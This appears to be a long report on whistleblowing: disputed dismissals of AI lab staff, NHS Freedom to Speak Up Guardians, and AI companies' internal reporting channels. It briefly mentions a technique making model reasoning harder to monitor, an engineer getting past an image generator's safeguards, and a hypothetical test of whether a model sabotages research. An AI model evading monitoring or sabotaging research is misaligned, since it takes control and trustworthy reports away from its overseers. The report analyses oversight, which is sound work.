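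Koch, writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, pointed to the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days after he signed. All three writers support AI whistleblowers and saw the dismissals as a warning against letting companies police themselves. But a company can sincerely welcome evaluators and still forbid its staff to contact them through private channels. The contrast would be more damaging to OpenAI if Korbak had used the channels it gave him, but nobody has published the messages that would show whether he did.

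OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or exactly which rules they broke. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Unlike a subpoena, the letter does not oblige OpenAI to reply.

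The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If the account is right, the employees told people who had the power to act, and those people put the schedule first.

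### Earlier disputes at OpenAI and Google

Leopold Aschenbrenner also lost his job at OpenAI after sharing material with outsiders. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. They cited one person with knowledge of the situation, and it was unclear what information either man had leaked.

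Aschenbrenner said on a podcast that June that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. The company gave him a formal warning for it. Some months later it dismissed him over a brainstorming document about preparing for artificial general intelligence, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often asked for feedback this way. By his account, OpenAI told him the security memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they had not led to his departure.

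Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 all say in their defence that they removed sensitive details before sharing anything. An employee and an employer can honestly disagree about whether a redacted document is still sensitive. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he did not consider a secret.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president in charge of product policy, in January, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation false. She had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. She worried that it would harm users and that OpenAI could not reliably keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI said that her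 departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. AIWI calls the case the "adult-mode firing", which implies that she was dismissed for opposing the feature.

In 2020, Timnit Gebru co-led a team at Google studying the ethics of AI. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and their tendency to reproduce bias. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions, including being told who had objected to the paper, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how Google treated women and minority staff. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that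 Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and came in too late for proper review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company, and Google promised to change how it handled certain departures. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out in March 2021 and reached a far larger audience because of the dispute.

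### Why retaliation is hard to recognise

An outsider who wants to know whether a dismissal was retaliation has to know whether the company would also have dismissed someone who behaved the same way but had never objected. The best evidence is how the company treated others who broke the same rule, and those records are usually in personnel files.

Suppose 50 employees of a lab broke its policy by using disappearing messages with outside researchers, and ten of them are known critics. The company dismisses three of the 50, all critics. If it had chosen them at random, the chance of this would be 10/50 × 9/49 × 8/48, or about 0.6%, so retaliation would look likely. But the company may have investigated only the five employees who knew about a leaked design, all of them critics because critics chose to work on that subject. Any three it dismissed would then be critics, whatever its motive.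 The public couldn't distinguish these two situations from the three names alone.

The timing of a dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation, because safety researchers whose job is to find problems raise objections all the time, and almost any dismissal will come soon after one. Timing is stronger evidence when the company had known about the employee's breach for months and acted only after the employee complained.

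A company may also have good reasons for not explaining itself. Describing a former employee's misconduct can lead to a defamation lawsuit, and describing the leaked information could repeat the leak. Former employees may be bound by confidentiality, and they naturally tell the version that favours them. If a reason is given only in conversation, as Korbak described, neither side has a document to produce.

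Managers may also dismiss an outspoken employee for a real breach that they would have forgiven in a colleague they liked. If the employee has made a protected report, California's SB 53 requires the company to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt probably would not count, because the law does not name outside evaluators or researchers as recipients. Warnings to a manager about a catastrophic risk might count. Even then, the company may be able to send the dispute to private arbitration, and the evidence might never become public.

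### How a disputed dismissal affects colleagues

If colleagues think the company punished someone for speaking up, they learn that speaking up is risky. A justified dismissal can have a similar effect when nobody explains it. An evaluator who knows that someone was fired for breaking a rule about outside contacts, but not which rule, may avoid calling METR even when the call is allowed.

In the earlier worked example, raising a concern internally was worth 3 to the employee, leaving and speaking was worth 2, and silence was worth 0. Suppose a colleague's dismissal persuades the employee that raising a concern internally carries a 1 in 20 risk of losing the job, a loss they value at 80. The expected loss is 0.05 × 80 = 4, so the value of raising the concern internally falls from 3 to −1, and leaving and speaking becomes the best option. This result depends only on what the employee believes,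 so it is the same even if the colleague deserved to be dismissed. A few disputed dismissals could therefore lead employees to wait until they leave to raise concerns.

It is uncertain whether this has happened at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote their letter a week after losing their jobs and had an obvious interest in the claim. Similar complaints predate their case. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Both accounts come from critics who had left. A count of the concerns that OpenAI staff raised in the months before and after October 2026 would be better evidence, though it would still miss staff who had already stopped speaking up.

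Dismissals can also provoke people to speak, as the protest over Gebru's showed. Wang called for a similar response at OpenAI, writing that the three would not be the last unless employees took a stand. But signing a protest with 2,000 colleagues takes less courage than being the next to criticise a paper review or a product launch.

### Leak investigations and the case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to look for leaks, since their secrets could help a rival or an attacker. OpenAI had particular reason to worry in autumn 2026. Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, authorities arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. There may even be a safety argument for keeping Astra's design secret, since other developers could copy a technique that makes a model's reasoning harder to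 monitor.

A leak investigation can catch a whistleblower as well as a spy or a careless employee. According to one anonymous source, OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. The tool looked for staff who had access to the leaked information, so if 40 people had opened the relevant document, it would list all 40, and 39 of them might be innocent. AIWI reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency about the tool's use, and that legal scholars raised questions about California's labour law.

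A company investigating a suspected leaker may also find a breach unrelated to the leak. Most people who have worked somewhere for a year have probably broken some rule about files, devices or access, and a company usually finds out only if it looks. OpenAI was searching for the source of an article about Astra, and by Wang's account it dismissed her over an email she had opened by mistake. The breach may have been real, but an employee nobody suspected of leaking could have done the same thing and kept their job.

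Asking to see a personal phone goes further than searching a work account. California law generally forbids employers from asking for access to personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee can refuse, but at-will employment makes refusing risky. Anyone who has used the phone to contact a regulator or a lawyer also has reason to worry that the employer will find out, even if the law protects the contact itself.

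### Critics who kept their jobs

In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who had criticised the "right to warn" letter in 2024, objected publicly to his employer's use of subpoenas. While fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI had subpoenaed more than seven nonprofits for their communications with Musk and information about their funding and their discussions of SB 53. Achiam wrote on X that speaking up was "possibly a risk to my whole career", and then that the subpoenas did not seem great. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended them as a legitimate way to find out who was behind the groups opposing the company.

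Achiam kept his job, but his role changed four months after his post. He had led the Mission Alignment team, seven people whose task was to promote OpenAI's mission. In February 2026 the company dissolved the team and made him its "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. The timing does not show whether the new title was a promotion, a way of sidelining him or neither.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks are not known to have suffered for publicly agreeing with parts of Jacob Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic. They risked less than Achiam did. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as Huamani reported, and its chief executive soon said he agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Their replies made Coxon's account more believable to outsiders, but did not ask Anthropic to change a particular decision.

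In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way around the safeguards of the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He then wrote to members of Congress and, in March 2024, to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, saying that the generator produced violent and sexual images from innocent requests. OpenAI said the technique he had reported did not get past its safety systems, and Microsoft said it had proper internal channels for such concerns. After CNBC published examples, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts Jones had used but left the product on sale, although he had asked for its withdrawal.

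Google employees won a larger concession in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

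Google is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing. Meredith Whittaker, one of the organisers, also helped lead a mass walkout over sexual harassment that November. In April 2019 she said Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against her, and she left that summer. Acting in a group did not protect later protesters either. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company said all of them had helped disrupt its offices, while the protest's organisers said some had only watched.

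### What separates the two groups

| Who spoke | Main audience while employed | Position of the company's leaders | Job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Managers and outside safety groups | Shared some of their aims | Lost |
| Aschenbrenner | Board members | Disagreed with many of his claims | Lost |
| Beiermeister | Colleagues | Planned to launch the feature | Lost |
| Gebru | Colleagues and managers | Rejected the paper | Lost |
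| Achiam | The public | Defended the subpoenas | Kept, with a new role |
| Hubinger and Marks | The public | Largely agreed | Kept |
| Jones | Managers, then officials and the public | Kept the product on sale | Kept |
| Project Maven signatories | The chief executive, then the press | Gave up the contract | Kept |

The people who kept their jobs mostly spoke publicly, while those who lost them had argued mainly inside the company or with a few people outside it. This is surprising, since public criticism should be riskier. One possible explanation is that a company can't easily fire a public critic without looking vindictive. Another is that Achiam, Hubinger, Marks and the Maven signatories revealed little confidential information, so their employers had no breach to investigate. OpenAI based its dismissals of Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Wang and Balesni on how they had handled information.

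Having leaders who agreed with them may have helped Hubinger and Marks, and the number of people who signed probably helped the Maven signatories, but neither factor explains what happened to Jones or Achiam. Jones wrote to the kind of officials whom whistleblower laws name as recipients of reports, which might have made Microsoft's lawyers more cautious about dismissing him. Achiam was senior and had a record of defending OpenAI. Secrecy doesn't explain Beiermeister's case, because OpenAI accused her of discrimination, or Gebru's, because Google objected to a research paper and an email about its treatment of staff.

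The table can't show which of at least four possible explanations matters, because it has only eight cases. Someone who criticises a lab publicly is visible whether or not a penalty follows, but someone who objects in a meeting usually becomes visible only after losing the job. The table therefore omits the many employees who have argued with a manager about safety and gone back to work the next day, which makes internal objections look more dangerous than they probably are. Colleagues also hear about the dismissals and may overestimate their own risk for the same reason.

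## Do speak-up schemes work? The evidence from hospitals

Hospitals in England publish far more than AI labs do about the concerns their staff raise. Since October 2016, every National Health Service (NHS) trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or community services, has had to appoint a *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian* to receive staff concerns in confidence and make sure they get an answer. Staff had brought nearly 190,000 cases to guardians by September 2025, and most of those who gave feedback that year said they would speak up again. But the main evaluation of the scheme did not measure whether it made patients safer, and many NHS staff who feel safe raising a concern still doubt that anyone will act on it.

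### Why England built a national scheme

In the late 2000s the public learned of poor care and high death rates at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. Sir Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired two inquiries into the failings. *Openness in the NHS* (McCarthy, Dawson and Martin, 2020) reports that many employees had known about the problems. Some had been reluctant to speak up, and managers had ignored others who did. Francis's 2013 report blamed the patients' suffering mainly on the trust's board, which had not listened enough to patients and staff.

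The problem was much older than Stafford. *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness* (Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods, 2018) points out that the first modern inquiry into failings in the NHS began with a nursing assistant's reports about Ely Hospital in Cardiff. Britain's 1998 whistleblower protection law had not made the managers at Stafford listen.

The government then asked Francis to examine how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. His 2015 review, *Freedom to Speak Up*, found that many staff kept quiet because they thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and that some who had spoken up had suffered for it, a harm that NHS documents call *detriment*. Francis also treated bullying as a safety issue. A nurse who is afraid of a surgeon, for example, may not point out a mistake during an operation. He proposed a Guardian for every trust as one of the review's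 20 principles.

### What a Guardian does with a concern

Suppose a nurse tells her ward manager that there are too few staff at night, and nothing changes. NHS policy recommends going to a line manager first and to a Guardian if that fails or isn't possible, so she emails the Guardian, who listens in confidence and explains her options. The Guardian then takes the concern to a manager who can deal with it, and can go to a director or the board if that manager doesn't respond. The Guardian follows the case and tells the nurse what has happened. When the case closes, the Guardian asks her whether she has been treated badly for speaking up and whether she would do it again.

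The Guardian must make sure that someone with the power to act hears the concern and answers it, but has no power to hire more nurses. Guardians also report the number and types of concerns to the trust's board, where one executive and one non-executive director (a board member who doesn't help run the trust) are responsible for speaking-up arrangements.

Francis recommended that the trust's chief executive appoint the Guardian, and the trust pays for the role. Guardians may therefore have to challenge the people who employ them. An employee in Detert and Treviño's study had the same worry about ombudsmen.

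The National Guardian's Office opened in April 2016 to support the scheme. It trained Guardians, wrote guidance, kept a public register and collected figures every quarter. It also reviewed how particular trusts handled concerns, and later studied the obstacles facing groups such as temporary and overseas-trained workers. It had no statutory powers, and its money came from NHS England, which runs the health service, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects it. The Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) recorded 1,519 Guardians in 820 organisations, including hospices, private providers and family doctors' practices.

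### How trusts set up the role

The most detailed evidence on the scheme comes from Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’*. They interviewed 87 Guardians in general hospital and mental health trusts by telephone, then spent three months in each of six trusts, where they observed Guardians at work for about 240 hours. This second stage included 116 interviews, seven of them with people in national organisations. The study examined how trusts introduced the role and did not measure whether it reduced harm to patients. Participants volunteered, so these trusts may have been more enthusiastic than average.

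Francis had let trusts decide what the role should involve, and most spent very little on it. Only 11 of the 87 Guardians worked full time in the role. Half had a day a week or less, and some had no time set aside. Most also had another job in the trust, such as nurse specialist or physiotherapist. A new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was also the Guardian. Senior managers told one Guardian to expect one or two concerns a year.

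Combining the Guardian role with another job had some advantages. A Guardian who was also a senior manager could get answers that a junior one could not, and Guardians who were clinicians had more credibility when a concern was about treatment. But staff sometimes thought a senior Guardian was too important to approach. More than a third of the Guardians got the role informally, often because a senior manager suggested it, and this could make staff doubt their independence.

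With so little time, Guardians dealt with individual concerns first and neglected the rest of the job. Some avoided attracting more concerns. One who had no time set aside for the role did not advertise the service because they could not have dealt with the response. Another resigned after problems that included having to discuss a worker's concern outside in the rain because they had no private room. Many found the work lonely and distressing, and some lost sleep over it.

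A trust can learn more by comparing concerns than by looking at each one separately. One Guardian checked concerns against incident reports, complaints and staff turnover to find parts of the trust in trouble. Another realised that porters were missing emails about the scheme because they had no access to computers. After the Guardian made a poster for them, porters raised several concerns and the trust changed the service. Many Guardians had no time for this work, and many boards did not ask for more than basic figures. Most Guardians did not record the ethnicity of people who spoke up, although Francis had found that staff from ethnic minorities faced extra barriers.

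Guardians' accounts of staff suffering for speaking up also differed from the official figures. Of the 87 Guardians, 59 (68%) said it happened in their organisation, while the national figures showed detriment in only about 5% of cases. Jones and colleagues call this a notable discrepancy, but both figures could be right, because the first is a share of Guardians and the second a share of cases. In 2018/19 there were about 500 Guardians and 12,244 cases, or roughly 24 cases each. If detriment occurred at random in 5% of cases, a Guardian with 24 cases would have about a 71% chance of seeing it at least once. The official figure may still be too low, because detriment can occur after a case closes and many people never return the feedback form.

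Some of the harm had happened before staff reached a Guardian. One Guardian described a ward manager whose trust moved her to another job after she told senior managers about serious risks to patients. The trust later apologised and offered to reinstate her, but some of her colleagues had already left in anger. Another Guardian met people who were about to resign because they had spoken up and nothing had happened. A third said staff often told them they would have left without a Guardian to talk to. These are the Guardians' own accounts, and nobody has measured whether the scheme reduces resignations.

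### What made the role work better

At a mental health trust that Jones and colleagues call Albany, leaders planned the role carefully but still misjudged it. They gave the Guardian, Delia (also a pseudonym), two and a half days a week, and she ended up working until two in the morning. Leaders had not expected most of her cases to concern bullying and other behaviour between staff. When she went with staff to meetings about their complaints, trade unions and the personnel department objected that she was doing their job. She stopped attending these meetings and began recommending that staff join a union. After a year, the trust made her full time and gave her a coach.

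A general hospital trust, which the study calls Concord, had a much harder time. Most of the leaders who had planned the Guardian role left as a result of a very critical inspection report, and their replacements took time to settle in. The Guardian had plenty of independence but little guidance. She managed many concerns effectively, but she also developed working practices with faults that nobody noticed until new leaders arrived who had worked with Guardians elsewhere.

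These cases show why independence is hard to arrange. A Guardian who knows the senior leaders well can raise a problem with them quickly, but may come to adopt their priorities. One without those ties can see the trust with fresh eyes, but may find that nobody important is paying attention. Jones and colleagues thought leaders' curiosity about what staff were telling them mattered more than whether the Guardian's office was near the chief executive's. Some leaders looked for signs of trouble in many kinds of information, while others wanted reassurance that the trust was complying with the rules.

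Jones and colleagues concluded that the Guardian role works best when leaders agree early on its purpose, write policies to match, review it often and give the Guardian enough time and money. They wanted every trust to provide a full-time post, a budget, a private place to work and psychological support, or explain why not. According to a summary by the study's funder, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the National Guardian's Office changed its guidance because of the findings.

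The recommendations are sensible, but they rest on the experience of Guardians and their colleagues rather than on a comparison of results. The researchers rated how closely each of the six trusts had followed the role's official job description, so a high rating did not mean that a trust had fixed more problems.

### Does training help people speak up?

Giving staff someone to talk to may not be enough if they don't know how to raise a problem or are too intimidated to try. Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies from several countries, published between 2008 and 2018, of training and other attempts to get health workers to speak up. Most had mixed or unclear results. Most took place in classrooms or simulated clinics, so few checked whether people spoke up more on real wards. Some took no measurements before the training began.

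Training for whole teams looked the most promising. Participants in several teamwork and communication courses rated themselves more likely to speak up afterwards. But these ratings measured intentions, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. A randomised trial of a conversation skills workshop for anaesthetists found no significant difference between participants and a control group.

One programme taught medical students how to report mistreatment by their teachers and gave them an anonymous way to report it. Jones and colleagues class the programme as effective because the share of students who knew the procedures rose from 67% to 100%, but fear of reprisal remained a major concern for the students. Dorset HealthCare, an NHS trust, raised completion of its speaking-up training from 33% to 89% within two years of making it compulsory. Staff who complete the training have heard of the scheme,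 but they may still decide not to use it.

Managers' behaviour often mattered more than the programme's design. In one study, 25 workplaces set up forums where staff could raise safety problems, and only seven succeeded. Success depended mainly on whether the lead doctor or practice manager encouraged discussion. Some of these leaders were used to running meetings and refused to give up control, and their colleagues stopped trying.

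In several studies, hospitals sent senior leaders to visit wards and ask staff about problems. At one hospital, the share of staff who agreed they were reporting more incidents rose from 30% to 90.5% over six years, and the hospital reported resolving 96% of the issues raised. Elsewhere, the visits turned into inspections, or leaders promised to deal with problems and did not. Broken promises could leave staff feeling less safe than before, so asking staff to raise concerns can do harm if leaders lack the means to respond.

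The review's closest thing to evidence about patients came from a programme of workshops, forums and online materials in ten hospitals. Workplace culture improved significantly in six of them over two years, and staff there reported no fear of speaking up. Death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, also fell more in those six. This is encouraging, but the six were not chosen at random. A well-run hospital might improve both its culture and its treatment for other reasons, and the programme involved much more than speaking up.

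### What a rising number of cases means

Guardians handled 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25, more than five times as many. The National Guardian's Office took the growth as a sign of increasing confidence in the scheme, but it might also mean that the health service was getting worse. The invented figures below show how the same rise could have different causes.

| Situation | Staff with a concern | Share who go to the Guardian | Cases |
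|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, if staff trust the Guardian more | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second year, if the hospital has more problems | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year, if staff trust their managers less | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The doubling is good news in only one of the three versions of the second year. The number of cases doesn't show which version occurred, but a survey that also covered withheld concerns, like the one in Swiss psychiatric hospitals, would help.

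Cases also grew simply because there were more Guardians to receive them. There were about 200 Guardians in 2017, all in NHS trusts, and more than 1,500 by 2026. Their number grew faster than the number of cases, although many of the newer Guardians work in small organisations. Cases have stopped rising for now. Guardians received 18,113 between April and September 2025, compared with 18,163 in the same months of 2024.

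Guardians have not always counted cases the same way either. Under national guidance, they were supposed to record every person who spoke up as a separate case, even when several raised the same issue, but one Guardian heard the same concern from 10 to 12 people and recorded it once. Others left out concerns they passed to the personnel department, or complaints about things like car parking. A new national records system, introduced in April 2025, should have made the figures more consistent.

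A low count is also hard to interpret. One manager told Martin and colleagues that a small community hospital had attracted little attention because it had few complaints, but staff there were not speaking up, and the trust was shocked by what it eventually found. Jones and colleagues also warned that celebrating every increase gave some trusts an incentive to seek higher numbers, even though a fall might be better news.

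Between April and September 2025, 17.0% of cases involved the safety or quality of patients' care, 41.6% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour, 39.2% involved workers' own safety or wellbeing, and 17.7% involved bullying and harassment. A case can belong to more than one category. Some Guardians complained that bullying cases had taken over a role they thought was meant for patient safety, though Francis had intended the role to cover both. Hospitals also have separate systems for reporting incidents, so these figures omit many concerns about patients.

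Guardians now hear more patient safety concerns than they did in 2019/20, although these make up a smaller share of their cases. They heard 3,083 in six months of 2025, compared with about 3,700 in all of 2019/20, when the share was 23% but there were far fewer cases overall.

Only 12.2% of the 2025 cases were anonymous, so most people who used the scheme were evidently willing to identify themselves to someone. But telling a Guardian in confidence is much less risky than telling a manager. Detriment was recorded in 475 cases (2.6%). Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback, 74.1% said they would speak up again. However, there was less than one response for every three cases, and people who have given up on the trust or left it are probably the least likely to reply.

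### Feeling safe without expecting action

The NHS also surveys its staff every year, including the large majority who have never contacted a Guardian. In 2025, 71.1% of respondents felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, 61.5% felt safe speaking up and 47.6% expected action.

These figures imply that at least 15.6% of staff felt safe raising a clinical concern without being confident of a response. The true share is probably higher, because some people who expected action may not have felt safe. Staff who feel safe but expect nothing to happen need to see managers deal with concerns, or at least explain why they won't. Sherf and colleagues' findings suggest that otherwise these staff may eventually stop speaking up.

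A Guardian can do only so much about it. The trust can keep a nurse's name confidential at almost no cost, but it may not be able to afford enough staff for her ward. A Guardian can still insist that the trust give her an answer, and an honest refusal may do less damage than no reply. The National Guardian's Office made "Follow-Up in Action" the theme of its 2025 awareness week, and warned that encouraging people to speak and then failing to respond could undermine the whole scheme.

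The survey's overall score for speaking up fell from 6.45 out of 10 in 2024 to 6.37, the lowest in five years. The change was small, but results worsened on all four questions behind the score, and the fall was larger among the more than 200,000 nurses and midwives who answered. Staff may have lost confidence because of pressures on the health service that no Guardian could relieve, and the score might have fallen further without the scheme, so the fall does not show that Guardians made matters worse. Still, nine years after every trust had to appoint a Guardian, fewer than half of staff expected their organisation to act on a concern.

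### Did national policy change the culture?

The survey results had been improving when the scheme began. McCarthy and colleagues compared staff and patient answers from before and after Francis's 2013 report, using surveys from as early as 2004 until 2017. For each question, they fitted one trend up to 2013 and another afterwards, then tested whether the two differed. The table gives three of their ten measures.

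| Measure | Average change per year before 2013 | Average change per year after 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rating of how fair and effective incident reporting was (1 to 5) | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Hospital inpatients' involvement in decisions (0 to 100) | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Whether mental health staff listened carefully to patients (0 to 100) | +0.3 | −1.9 |

The staff rating covered whether the organisation treated people fairly after an error, took action and told them about changes. By 2017 it was about 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale than if the earlier trend had continued, which is a modest gain. Other measures of staff opinion also rose over the whole period, but did not clearly rise faster after 2013. In mental health care, patients' experience got worse, though the statistical models fitted those data poorly.

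Guardians can explain little of the improvement, because they started in late 2016 and the data end in 2017. The timing doesn't prove that Francis's report caused it either, because the government also changed hospital inspections and introduced a legal duty to tell patients about serious mistakes. There was no similar health service without these reforms to compare with England's.

Martin and colleagues asked people in charge of the reforms how the work was going. Between July 2017 and January 2018 they interviewed 38 people in healthcare organisations, mostly senior managers but including eight Guardians, and 13 others such as policymakers and regulators. Most found it manageable to appoint a Guardian and write a policy. Changing what staff expected to happen when they spoke up was much harder. An old disciplinary case could keep a team quiet for years, and the teams that most needed help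 were often isolated ones that managers knew little about.

Publicity about how the NHS and its regulators had treated two junior doctors, Hadiza Bawa-Garba and Chris Day, made doctors at other trusts suspicious of Guardians, who had played no part in either case. Some managers thought the new legal duty to be open with patients was counterproductive because the threat of prosecution frightened people. Others complained that recording and monitoring concerns distracted from dealing with them.

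The managers put more faith in ordinary contact with staff. One group of executives carried a small budget on their visits to buy equipment when someone pointed out a need. Another chief executive left critical comments uncensored on a staff blog. The managers were still cautious about the results, and one said of the trust's openness that "you don't know what you don't know". Their caution is telling because they were describing their own efforts and had reason to present them well.

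### The argument over closing the national office

Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended in July 2025 that trusts and other providers take over the responsibilities of the National Guardian's Office. The office closed on 30 June 2026. Guardians remain compulsory under the standard NHS contract for 2026/27. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* explains that NHS England now hosts their training, collects data and answers their questions, while each organisation must publish its Guardian's contact details and provide any further training and support.

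The case for closing the National Guardian's Office is that listening to staff is part of running a hospital, and a separate national body could let boards treat it as someone else's job. NHS England can also combine Guardians' figures with staff surveys and reports of patient harm, and it has more authority over trusts than the office had. Many of the people consulted thought the office's reviews had not yet had their intended effect. Saving money was a minor consideration at most, since the office's last annual budget was about £1.6 million.

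The strongest objection is that a Guardian in dispute with a chief executive may hesitate to ask for help from NHS England, because it oversees the trust. NHS England has promised to keep its confidential advice to Guardians separate from its work on whistleblowers' disclosures. NHS England and the inspectorate funded the old office, so it was not wholly independent either, but it was not responsible for a trust's performance.

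Closure will also leave gaps in national data and in support for Guardians. The national figures for 2026/27 cover only NHS trusts and the boards that plan local services, which together have about a third of all Guardians. The national psychological support service for Guardians ends on 31 December 2026, after which employers must arrange their own. People consulted had little confidence that local services would be as consistent or confidential. Interviews by Jones and colleagues support this doubt, since most trusts chose to do very little when they were free to decide.

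The office had not solved that problem. In its last year, its support team took 184 calls, more than a third of them from Guardians who needed help with the role itself, often because they had too little time or backing from their leaders. The office could advise a trust to give its Guardian more time but could not require it. The Care Quality Commission, whose ratings trusts take seriously, will now check trusts' speak-up arrangements during inspections. That could achieve more than the office's guidance did if inspectors ask how many hours the Guardian has and what happened to the concerns staff raised, as well as whether the trust's website names a Guardian.

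## What internal channels have AI labs built, and are they trusted?

All five frontier AI labs say that staff can raise concerns internally without being punished. By June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a policy explaining how, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). No lab regularly publishes how many concerns its staff raise or what happens to those concerns, so outsiders can judge the design of these channels but not their results.

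### What each company has published

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In January 2026 it replaced that three-page document with a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy, which applies to employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). The policy separates misconduct, such as breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's AI policies, from "AI safety concerns", which it defines as any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Someone can therefore raise a safety concern even if nobody has broken a rule.

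OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first, but they can go at any time to the Compliance department or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting system that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance now runs the line and can exchange messages with the people who use it without learning who they are. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. Staff may go to government agencies or Congress without telling the company, but OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

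Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic updated it in early 2026, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Other misconduct is covered by a separate policy that Anthropic had not published by the time of the index. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

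Google DeepMind relies on Google's code of conduct, which describes several ways to raise a concern and includes a promise not to retaliate. Meta summarises its whistleblower policy in its code of conduct but keeps the full text internal. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are also mainly for their own staff.

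| Company | Public policy | Who receives a safety report | Route to the board that avoids management |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance | None described in its policy; Compliance may pass a report on |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer | President, who is also a director, if the report is about the officer |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code | Several recipients under Google's code | Separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors, according to the AI Safety Index |
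| Meta | No, only a summary | Chief AI officer and others, under the planned procedure | None found |
| xAI | No | Personnel department oversees reports, as of 2025 | None found |

### A safety test cut short

Suppose an OpenAI evaluator has two weeks to test whether a new model would sabotage research it is helping with. Her manager stops the test after four days so that the model can launch on time. She has already told her manager she objects, so she reports the decision through the Integrity Line.

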